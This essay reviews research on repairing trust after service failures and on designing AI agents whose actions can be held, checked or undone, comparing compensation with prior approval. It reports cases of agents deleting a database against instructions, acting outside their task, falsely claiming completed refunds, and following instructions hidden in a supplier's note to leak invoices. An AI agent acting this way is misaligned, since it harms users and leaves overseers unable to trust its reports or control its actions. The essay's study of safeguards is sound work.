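Repeated apologies eventually reduced spending. When some of the riders had a second late trip, the researchers sent half of them a second apology, and they did the same after a third late trip. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2% over the next week. The second made no significant difference. The third significantly reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies with coupons. Halperin and colleagues explain this by treating an apology as an implicit promise that the next trip will be better, so another late trip breaks the promise and is further evidence against the company. Another possible explanation is that a third email reminds riders of the first two delays.

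The coupons worked better after slightly or extremely late trips than after moderately late ones. Halperin and colleagues suggest that riders blame extreme delays on weather or traffic. But their illustration assumes that delays at good and bad companies follow two bell curves of equal width, which would make a longer delay always stronger evidence that the company is bad. The explanation works only if extreme delays usually have outside causes at good and bad companies alike.

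### When a good recovery beats no failure

Some researchers have claimed that a company can come out ahead after a failure. According to the "service recovery paradox", customers can be more satisfied after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined studies that tested this by comparing an excellent recovery with no failure at all. A positive correlation in the table below means that the recovery produced the better result:

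| Outcome | Independent samples | People | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | +0.125 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −0.07, not significant |
| Willingness to recommend the company | 6 | 672 | −0.08, not significant |
| The company's image | 2 | 762 | −0.08, not significant |

The paradox therefore holds for satisfaction, with an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but the studies don't show that customers become more likely to return. Only one study measured trust, so the researchers couldn't calculate an average for it.

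These results are compatible because satisfaction is mostly about what has already happened, while trust is about what the customer expects to happen next. A hotel guest who gets a free suite after a lost booking may be delighted with how the staff handled it and still doubt that the hotel will have a room next time. Repeat purchases depend on both satisfaction and trust, as well as price and the alternatives, so a rider who doesn't trust Uber's estimates may keep using it because the bus is slower.

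Even for satisfaction, the correlation varied widely, from 0.495 in studies of hotels to 0.044 in studies of restaurants and −0.057 elsewhere. The studies also covered only excellent recoveries. De Matos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that few real recoveries leave customers satisfied, so a company can't expect an ordinary refund to have this effect.

Severity matters too. An apology may be enough for a guest who has to wait at a hotel desk, but probably not for one who misses a flight because of the wait. Individual studies suggest that the paradox is also more likely after a first failure, when the cause seems temporary, and when the company had little control over it. The last two conditions are hard for an AI agent's operator to meet. If the agent misread a date because of a weakness in its model, it may well do so again, and the operator had some control over the cause because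 it chose the model.

### Trust after a machine's mistake

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. Their average trust score was 65.3 before they started, 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully, and 57.0 after it failed. The robot apologised and displayed a sad face, and the score then rose to 65.6, a recovery of 44% of the lost trust. When the robot failed in the second task and responded the same way, 38% of the lost trust returned. Trust ended at 61.0, 4.3 points below where it started. These scores don't show how much trust would have returned without an apology.

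Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises were tried, and none fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that people may not have had time to regain trust between violations. Promises are especially risky because trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks one than when it fails again after a simpler attempt at repair, according to research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). This fits the results of Uber's third apology.

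The best repair also depends on whether people take the mistake as a sign that a machine is incompetent, or that it is dishonest or disregards their wishes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* treats most AI errors as failures of competence, for which it recommends explaining the cause and the system's limits. But *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* warns that a failure of competence can also make people doubt a system's integrity.

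Agents that take actions are more likely to lose their users' trust. When Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything without permission, the user had reason to see disobedience as well as a technical fault. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find 6,623 accounts of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 7.5% of them, the agent had acted outside its task, and in 10.3% it had reported doing something it had not done. People post about unusual experiences, so these figures don't show how common such failures are. But an agent that falsely reports a refund gives its user a reason to doubt its later reports, even when they are true.

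Agents also face a disadvantage that advisers do not. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites research by Daronnat showing that mistaken actions damage trust more than mistaken inaction. Compensation usually has to deal with mistaken actions.

*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) argues that a good recovery could strengthen a user's relationship with a chatbot, because repairing broken trust between people sometimes deepens it. This is an argument by analogy, and the robot scores above suggest only partial recovery.

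### Whether an automatic apology counts

People wrote Uber's apologies in advance, and software sent them after each late trip. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) calls a scripted apology with a mechanical trigger a "rote apology", such as the recorded message that plays while a caller waits on hold. A language model can instead write a new apology that describes the particular mistake, which may seem better.

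Ashktorab and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of 12 features of a full apology as a benchmark. An agent can satisfy some of them, such as stating the facts accurately and addressing the person it harmed. Whether it can accept blame, mean what it writes or feel regret is much less clear. Committing to do better is also difficult, because an agent restored to a checkpoint may have no record of its promise, and whether it repeats the mistake depends partly on the people who choose its model and permissions. Ashktorab and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot can really apologise, but suggest that its words may be "quasi-apologies", which would count as apologies if a person said them sincerely.

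In one experiment, 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a citation, or gave career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same correction. Overall, they preferred apologies that explained the mistake and liked a bare "I'm sorry" least. After the stereotyped advice, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the harm, and after the invented citation, they had no clear preference. About 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said it made excuses or shifted the blame.

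Every option included an apology and a successful correction, and participants judged mistakes that affected a fictional user. The results are therefore useful for wording an apology, but they don't show whether apologising restores trust.

It may also matter who apologises. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots were responsible for their actions, 31% of the explanations placed control with the people behind the chatbots, and 39% described chatbots as mere code. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* cites a study by Liu and Cao in which an AI agent's apology could work better than a human's if the failure had a technical or outside cause, while a human's worked better if the failure was internal or due to human error. This suggests that if a firm's employee gave the agent the wrong date, the employee should apologise to the client.

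Money can be part of an apology. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only makes up for a loss. On the dominant view, which she questions, compensation can't fully repair a moral harm without an apology or punishment. In the Uber results, by contrast, the coupon increased spending without an explicit apology, but this doesn't show that customers felt Uber had put right a wrong.

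Halperin and colleagues' model helps explain why words alone did so little. An apology changes a customer's beliefs only if good companies are more likely to make it than bad ones, and that usually requires the company to give something up. An operator gives up almost nothing when its language model apologises, and a careless operator's agent can apologise as gracefully as a careful one's. Agents can also apologise too much. Mittal and colleagues count excessive flattery and apology as a type of failure, and 13 of the 16 users they asked about it had experienced it. In one account from Reddit, an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times.

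Changing what the agent can do may be more convincing. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions that can act on their computers, one participant's agent modified files and broke its own messaging connection. The participant then restricted it to read-only access. Another felt hurt when her agent forgot things, even though she knew the cause was technical. She told the agent so, then worked with it on design changes to stop it from happening again, and generally felt that trust could be restored. A third lost patience after the same failure happened many times. These are individual experiences, but in the first two, the repair included a change that made the mistake less likely to recur.

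How an error's severity changes the effect of a machine's apology needs more testing. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan an experiment in which a warehouse robot makes a minor or serious error and then gives an ordinary or humorous apology. They expect humour to help after minor errors but to lose its advantage or backfire after serious ones.

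These experiments all concern people who use the machine or buy the service, but an agent can also harm someone who has never dealt with it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that was exploring a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. A good apology to the user might have kept the user's trust, but the member was the one owed an apology. That member had no relationship with the agent or its user, and might never find out why the place was gone.

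## Delaying an effect instead of compensating for it

An action that can't be undone may still be easy to cancel before it happens. If an agent's software cancels an email that is still waiting to go out, nobody has read it, so nobody needs a correction, a refund or an apology. Even a well-written correction sent an hour later can't achieve that. This is why Gray wanted real actions to wait until the transaction had committed.

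### The output commit problem

Systems that recover from crashes by returning to a checkpoint need a similar rule. Suppose several programs exchange messages, and each saves a checkpoint from time to time. A program that crashes returns to its last checkpoint and loses its record of the messages it has sent since. Any program that received one of those messages must also return to a checkpoint from before the message arrived. Otherwise it would have a record of receiving a message that no program has a record of sending. These rollbacks can force further ones, in the worst case back to the start of the computation.

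Once a customer has received a message, a system can't restore them to the state they were in before it arrived. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

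Suppose a program emails a customer an invoice for $340, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before calculating the amount. If an exchange rate has changed in the meantime, the program may send a second invoice for $355. The customer then has two invoices, but the program has a record of only one. To prevent this, the system can save a checkpoint before it releases each output. It can also log every event that might turn out differently on a second run, so it can replay those events exactly. Both methods delay the output and may slow the program down. An agent's system would have to log the language model's responses as well as the tools' replies, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

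Solving the output commit problem ensures that the system has a record of what it sent, but the invoice may still be wrong. To catch a wrong invoice, the system has to hold it until a person or program has checked it.

### Five seconds for an email, four hours for a bounce

Gmail introduced a delay for this purpose in 2009. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, describes emailing the wrong person and wondering why Gmail could undo almost everything except sending. The new feature held each message for five seconds and showed an "Undo" link. If the user's browser crashed during those seconds, Gmail still sent the message. An undo window is a period like this, in which a user can cancel an effect without leaving a trace.

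Leggett theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. Internet News' *Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* reported this as a result of testing, but Leggett's post gives no figures. Users can now choose a window of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. A longer window also delays correct emails for longer. If one email in 200 is wrong, a 30-second window delays the other 199 by a total of about 100 minutes to give the sender a chance to stop that one.

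Brown and Patterson used a much longer window in their email server. If an operator misconfigures a server so that it rejects valid mail, each sender gets a bounce message reporting the failure. Because the server never replays a request that someone has seen fail, an immediate bounce would make the rejection final. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final bounce, typically by four hours. If the operator fixed the mistake in that time, the server could deliver the mail as if it had never rejected it.

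However, senders who mistype an address want to know immediately, so the server notified them at once that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying for the length of the window. This notice was also an external effect, but it remained true whether or not the operator fixed the server, so it never needed a correction.

The method works for mail delivery because senders don't wait for a result. People do wait when they open a message or create a folder, so Brown and Patterson's server answered those requests immediately. The definition of each request type had to include whether the result could be delayed and, if so, for how long.

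### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an agent's entire task. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and prepares a message for the engineers' Slack channel. Each call looks reasonable by itself, but the summary may include the key and expose it in the channel.

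Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. It makes file changes in a temporary copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as though the changes were real. It holds external actions in an outbox until release. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, the agent's permission, and an idempotency key. A single record covers the whole task, so Cordon can trace the secret from the log to the summary to the Slack message even if the summary rewords it.

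When the agent has finished, Cordon checks everything together. Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a task T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy at time t. The condition requires the task to satisfy all three, the external effects E to still be in the outbox, and the file writes W and deletions D to still be reversible by Cordon. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the external actions. Otherwise it discards both.

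Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while versions of existing defences, such as output filters and rules for individual tools, stopped 14 before any harm, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

The figure of 14 combines results for nine kinds of defence, each tested on five kinds of risk, so it doesn't measure any single defence or all nine working together. The researchers also built the tasks around the sort of risk Cordon looks for. Three of the five kinds of risk involved writing or deleting files, so only 18 of the 45 tasks tested whether Cordon could stop information from leaving.

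A system that blocked everything would also have stopped all 45, so the results on ordinary tasks matter too. On parts of two standard benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. Their success rate on τ-bench was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without, and on Terminal-Bench it was 100% in both cases.

The risky tasks took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they averaged 31.35 seconds when the test approved every flagged action. When it rejected every one, they averaged 23.64 seconds because Cordon ended them early. The reported times imply that each approval took about 12 seconds, but a person in a meeting could take much longer.

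In a separate test of file recovery, Cordon discarded a failed agent's changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and work resumed correctly in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work never resumed correctly. When a clean-up command was added, work resumed correctly in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git did not restore file permissions.

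### Atomix: holding some effects and compensating for others

Cordon holds every external action until the end, which would be awkward for a travel agent that needs to know whether the hotel has a room. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that treats each tool call according to its reversibility class:

- **Reversible** effects, including bookings that cost something to cancel, happen immediately. The agent gets the hotel's real reply, and Atomix compensates if the task fails.
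- **Bufferable** effects, such as changes to local files, wait in a private area until commit.
- **Irreversible** effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait at the tool. The agent gets a reply confirming only that the action is in a queue.

Before it releases a held effect, Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same resource to settle. Suppose one agent is moving a hotel booking from 5 May to 12 May while a second agent reads the old date and queues an email to the guest. Atomix numbers the first agent's transaction 7 and the second's 8. Each resource has a frontier, a counter that reaches 8 only when every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the resource has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

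frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

The email therefore waits for transaction 7. Once that commits, Atomix finds that the booking has changed since the second agent read it. It discards the email and has the agent try again, this time with 12 May. A system that sent the email immediately would have had to send the guest a correction.

To test the holding of emails, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a task that should have been abandoned for one of five reasons: a tool failed, a call timed out, the agent chose a different plan, its information went out of date, or a final check rejected the task. They ran 100 trials for each reason and counted the unwanted emails that went out:

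| Method | Unwanted emails, out of 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel operations for each tool | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback, with a rule for holding emails | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

All the methods delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because each method either always or never failed for a given reason. The saga, for example, sent the email every time except when the final check rejected the task. This saga also relied on compensation alone. A saga that left the email until after its pivot, as engineers advise, would not have sent it when an earlier step failed.

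Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails, so Atomix's advantage over them is mostly convenience. A programmer writes about 17 lines of code to connect each tool to Atomix, compared with 50 and 30 for the other methods.

Atomix also led only narrowly in a test of recovery from failures. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, leaving no duplicates or other unwanted effects. With checkpoint and replay, it finished 53% cleanly, which is one task fewer, and with the other six methods, 0% to 7%. The failure rate was deliberately harsh, since a task with ten calls would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding every failure (0.7¹⁰).

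The evidence for waiting on earlier work is stronger. When four simulated agents worked on the same orders, locking each call separately still allowed about five conflicting changes per run, such as cancelling an order and also changing its address. Atomix allowed none. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. Without its check for outdated information, Atomix did little better than locking each call separately.

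Atomix does not check whether an action is valid. In 22 trials with invalid actions, it committed all 22, and adding a separate check stopped every one. It also relies on programmers to describe effects and resources correctly. Putting effects in the wrong class released 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials, and listing too few of the resources a tool touches led to 66 conflicts in 200.

Atomix also cannot guarantee that two held effects happen together. If it releases an email announcing a payment and the payment then fails, the email has already been sent. The payment should go first, for the same reason that a saga puts its riskiest step at the pivot.

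### Asking a supplier and using the answer

Suppose an agent hiring chairs for an event must email a supplier to ask the price of 200 chairs before deciding whether to order them. If one transaction covers the whole task, the agent gets stuck. The email isn't sent until the transaction commits, the transaction can't commit until the agent finishes, and the agent can't finish until the supplier replies. Confirming to the agent that the email is queued doesn't help, because the agent needs the price to continue.

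The operator has to split the task into two transactions. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend using one for each phase of an agent's work, which here would give the following steps:

1. The agent drafts the question, and the system holds it while a check compares the address, date and quantity with the event plan.
2. The system releases the question, which ends the first transaction.
3. The supplier offers 200 chairs for $1,200.
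4. The agent starts a second transaction, reads the event plan again and drafts an order. The system holds and checks the order before releasing it.

Now suppose the event needs only 20 chairs and the agent misread the number. What remains to be repaired depends on when somebody notices:

| When somebody notices | What the agent can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| While the question is waiting | Change the draft | Nothing outside the firm |
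| After the question has gone, but before the order has | Discard any draft order and ask again about 20 chairs | The supplier has wasted some time and may have turned away another customer |
| After the order has gone | Ask the supplier to reduce it | Perhaps a fee, or a refusal |

Splitting the task turns it into a saga of two steps, with a delay before each. The agent can reduce the harm from a mistake in the first step by asking for as little as possible. A request for a price burdens the supplier less than a request to reserve 200 chairs, and it still gives the agent the information it needs.

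### Waiting too long, or with nobody watching

Some messages lose their value when delayed. In Cordon's example, the engineers would learn about the outage only after the agent had finished investigating it. As with Brown and Patterson's immediate notice, the agent could tell the engineers at once that there is an outage and hold only the summary that might contain the key. Even a short hold may be too long for a bid that closes in two minutes.

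The facts behind a message can also change while it waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a saved dataset into use after reading that it has passed validation. The dataset's version number changes if someone then adds an audit note, which leaves the plan safe, or if the data fails a later validation, which makes the plan unsafe. A check that looks only at the version number blocks the plan in both cases. For the chair order, rechecking that the event is still on and still needs 20 chairs would be better than rejecting the order because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the plan.

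A delay prevents harm only if someone or something checks for mistakes while it lasts. Gmail's five-second delay can work because the writer is still at the screen. If an agent queues an email at 3 a.m. with a four-hour window and its user starts work at 9, the email goes out two hours before anyone could read it. Even a user who is awake won't catch every mistake. If an agent writes ten wrong emails in a month, and its user reads half of them in time and recognises 60% of those as wrong, the user can stop three. A program can check every email within seconds, but only for mistakes that its rules or model can detect.

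Releasing a delayed action can also go wrong. An outbox that crashes just after sending an email may send it again when it restarts, so the receiver has to discard duplicates, as *VirtualSet* (2026) notes. Cordon does not resend an action it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. This avoids ordering the chairs twice, but if the first order never arrived, the event will have no chairs unless someone checks Cordon's records and contacts the supplier.

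## Compensation afterwards compared with approval beforehand

If a person had to check every action before its release, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day would need hundreds of checks. Letting the agent act, and correcting whatever goes wrong, would save that work, and sagas seem to offer a precedent:

1. Commerce already runs on steps that people take first and correct later.
2. Most of what AI agents do consists of such steps.
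3. Agents may therefore take these steps without anyone approving each one.

The developers of GoEx, which has people check results, reasoned in a similar way.

### How commerce corrects itself

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that banks void fraudulent payments, social media companies take down posts, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. The paper proposes similar arrangements for agents, called "rollbacks", which include both exact reversal and compensation. For example, two users could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

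However, the same businesses also check some actions in advance. Chan and colleagues note that banks can freeze an account or review a payment after unusual activity, and that many websites ask for confirmation when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. The precedent therefore supports requiring advance approval for a few suspicious actions, rather than for none.

Correcting mistakes afterwards also depends on institutions that took time to build. Card disputes, for example, work because the cardholder and the shop both have contracts with banks that know who they are, and because the law gives the cardholder a right to dispute a charge. Chan and colleagues expect some companies to resist similar arrangements for agents, because a merchant can't predict demand if customers' agents keep undoing orders at varying rates. They suggest that governments might have to intervene, as the US government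 did with card disputes. Until such arrangements exist, an agent that books a room by emailing a small hotel has to rely on the hotel's goodwill to undo the booking.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence that agents mostly take correctable steps. It examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

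Experienced users also seem to approve less and intervene more. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users do so in over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A defender of acting first could argue that these users have learned to supervise an agent without approving every step.

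Many calls only read information and need no correction, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that people could compensate for the other 99.2%. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. The sample also provides little evidence about agents working alone, because 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Even a small risk per call can add up over a task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible call.

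Claude labelled the calls and judged each one in isolation, which can miss a harm that several calls cause together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then emails the file to the auditor. The user allowed emails to the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name, but the email discloses what the user wanted to keep private.

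### Errors that report success

A saga starts compensating when a step reports failure or somebody cancels the task, but many of an agent's mistakes lead to neither. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Changing the name back would have easily and exactly undone the renaming, but no call had failed, so nothing triggered the compensation.

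In the study's sample of 95 failed runs, an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29, and no response fully removed the error. Evidence against the error appeared before the end of 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. An AI model labelled the runs. Because the tasks had no effects on outside systems, these figures show how poorly agents notice mistakes but not how well they compensate for them.

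Agents also report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed customer-service runs on τ²-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. In a typical false claim, an agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

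Having another model check the work helped little. Advani asked five models to tell real successes from false ones, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The agents' confident closing messages misled the models. A much simpler program that looked for telltale words and phrases scored 0.83.

An agent can make a mistake even when the final database is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 received full marks but a model judge had flagged a violation of procedure. The violation was real in 30 of them. Examples included quoting a wrong fare and promising benefits that the airline's policy did not mention. Comparing the final database with the expected one would reveal nothing to compensate for, although a customer might already be relying on the promise.

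People who review the work afterwards miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

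Checking only at the end also makes an error harder to trace. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people described reading an agent's whole history from the beginning to find where it had gone wrong. But one participant said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

### One mistake made 2,000 times

A compensation that works well for one customer can fail for thousands. Suppose an agent misreads a price list and emails 2,000 customers an offer to renew for $90 instead of $190. An employee writing to customers one at a time might reach 20 before a colleague noticed the mistake. If the firm's staff can settle 40 complaints a day, the last of the agent's 2,000 customers waits 50 working days.

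Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about demand. Attackers who hijack many agents at once could cause a surge of requests to undo actions, and somebody has to review those requests. Hijacked agents can also spread the attack by sending malicious messages to other agents. The operator of the messaging system could delete those messages to stop the spread, but would still have to deal with what the hijacked agents had already done.

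Repetition does help in one way, because the same correction may work for everyone. It also means that selective approval takes little effort, since someone who checks the first five renewal emails could stop the other 1,995.

### People who never agreed to be compensated

A customer who buys from a shop accepts its refund policy, but a person who loses a place on a waiting list because of someone else's agent has not agreed to any such terms. If that person doesn't know an agent was involved, they can't report the error, and the agent's operator may never discover that it owes them compensation.

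*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that each action have an identifier that an affected person can use to challenge it. A customer should be able to get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent software. This would help only people who know that an agent affected them.

Approval doesn't obtain the stranger's consent either, because it comes from the agent's user. But it can prevent harm to someone the operator might never be able to find.

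### What approval catches

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people decide whether to approve agents' actions. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of these harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The rate fell to 32.5% when they could also see the exact action, the original instructions and a full log. It was 24.2% when the display connected these facts and stated what the action would do, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

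Better information took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the best display. People also refused more legitimate requests with the best display, 14.2% compared with 8.3%.

In ordinary work, far fewer than half of requests are harmful, so people may be less alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system asking for 500 approvals a day could be less safe than one asking for five, because by the 300th routine request a tired reviewer just clicks "Approve". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so this doesn't mean that users miss 93% of errors.

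Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that uses undo to make approval better informed. Caper saves a copy of a coding agent's workspace, runs the proposed command there without network access, and shows a separate model what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy. Seeing the changes helps because a command that normally deletes temporary files might also delete the source code in a particular project, and an approver who sees only the command can't tell.

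On 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool, Caper allowed harm in 8. Six existing systems each allowed harm in at least 36, including one that lets an agent work in a staging area before a person reviews the result. Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. It can't preview an effect outside the workspace, such as a client's reaction to an email.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a firm is deciding whether its agent should ask before changing a customer's booking. If the agent acts first and the firm compensates for errors, the average loss per action is

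p[ds(c + r) + (1 − ds)L]

If a person approves each action, the average loss is

a + pmL

The values below are invented for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that are wrong | 0.01 |
| d | Share of errors that someone notices in time | 0.8 |
| s | Share of noticed errors for which compensation succeeds | 0.9 |
| c | Cost of a compensation | $5 |
| r | Residual harm after a successful compensation | $2 |
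| L | Loss from an uncorrected error | $100 |
| a | Cost of one approval | $0.50 |
| m | Share of errors that the approver misses | 0.3 |

In 10,000 actions, the agent makes 100 errors. If it acts without prior approval, the firm notices 80 of them and successfully compensates for 72, which costs $504 including residual harm. The other 28 errors cost $2,800, so the average loss is about $0.33 per action. If reviewers approve actions beforehand, their time costs $5,000 and they miss 30 errors, which cost another $3,000. That averages $0.80 per action, so compensating afterwards is cheaper.

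The result reverses for an action that nothing can compensate for, such as emailing a patient's records to a stranger. If L is $1,000 and s is 0, acting first costs an average of $10 per action and approval costs $3.50.

A larger loss does not by itself make approval cheaper. If L is $1,000 and s is still 0.9, acting first costs $2.85, which is less than the $3.50 for approval. With these values, acting first is cheaper however large L is, because approvers miss 30% of errors and compensation leaves only 28% uncorrected. But if the firm notices only half of the errors, approval is cheaper whenever L exceeds about $187.

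The firm could also do both. Tallam lists rollback, pausing an agent and referring a decision to a person as interventions that one system can combine. For a compensable action with L at $1,000, approving first and compensating for errors the approver misses would cost about $1.36, less than either method alone. This assumes that those errors are no harder to notice later, but they may well be harder, since whatever fooled the approver could also fool a later reviewer.

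Automatic approval could change the comparison again. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that a model-based check in Claude Code missed 17% of real cases in which the agent overstepped. If a similar check cost one cent and missed 17% of booking errors, approval would cost $0.18 per action, compared with $0.33 for acting first. But a check designed to catch overstepping might be much worse at catching a wrong date.

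The formulas leave out what is lost when good actions are refused or undone. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after someone falsely accused them of a mistake. This over-correction fell by about 72% when destructive reversals were blocked until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. Some compensations may therefore need approval beforehand.

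A firm can also get a misleading answer by counting only its own losses. If an error costs a stranger $100 and the stranger never complains, the firm loses nothing and has no financial reason to pay for approval. A fair comparison of the two methods has to include everyone's losses in L and r.

### Whether easy reversal makes people careless

Chan and colleagues worry that easy reversal would create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Users might monitor their agents less, and developers might put less effort into oversight tools, leaving whoever runs the reversal system to pay for their mistakes. One remedy is to treat reversal like insurance and charge users a premium or part of the cost of each claim.

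*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares the problem to the long-running debate over whether seat belts make people drive less carefully. It recommends keeping a permanent record of every reversal, even a perfect one, and using it to decide how far to trust the agent. Without that record, an agent whose many mistakes were all reversed could look as reliable as one that made none.

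A modest drop in users' attention could cancel out the benefit of a better compensation system. In the booking example, suppose a new system raises s from 0.9 to 0.99, but users become less attentive and d falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The average loss then rises from $0.33 to $0.36.

Neither paper measures whether users of agents behave this way. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often gives some reason to doubt that they stop watching. But the study didn't compare actions that users could undo with actions they couldn't, so it doesn't test the worry directly.

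### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

Researchers have measured approval more directly than compensation:

| Quantity | Measured for agents | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | Failures per task on benchmarks, such as 1,730 of 9,876 runs in Advani's data | Errors per action in everyday use |
| Detection, d | Problems flagged in 31% of failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | How often someone notices in time to compensate |
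| Success of compensation, s | Recovery in simulated services, as in UndoBench | Success with real companies |
| Cost of compensation, c, and residual harm, r | Very little. The Uber study measured lost spending, but after late trips | Fees, staff time and lost trust after agents' errors |
| Uncorrected loss, L | Individual incidents | Typical losses for each kind of action |
| Cost of approval, a | 16 to 39 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study | The cost of interrupting people and waiting for them |
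| Missed errors, m | 24% to 55% of harmful requests in the same study | The rate when harmful requests are rare |

The $0.50 used for an approval is about 33 seconds of work at $54 an hour, which fits the measured times. The 0.3 used for m is also within the measured range. The case for acting first depends on the values of 0.8 for d and 0.9 for s, which have no comparable support.

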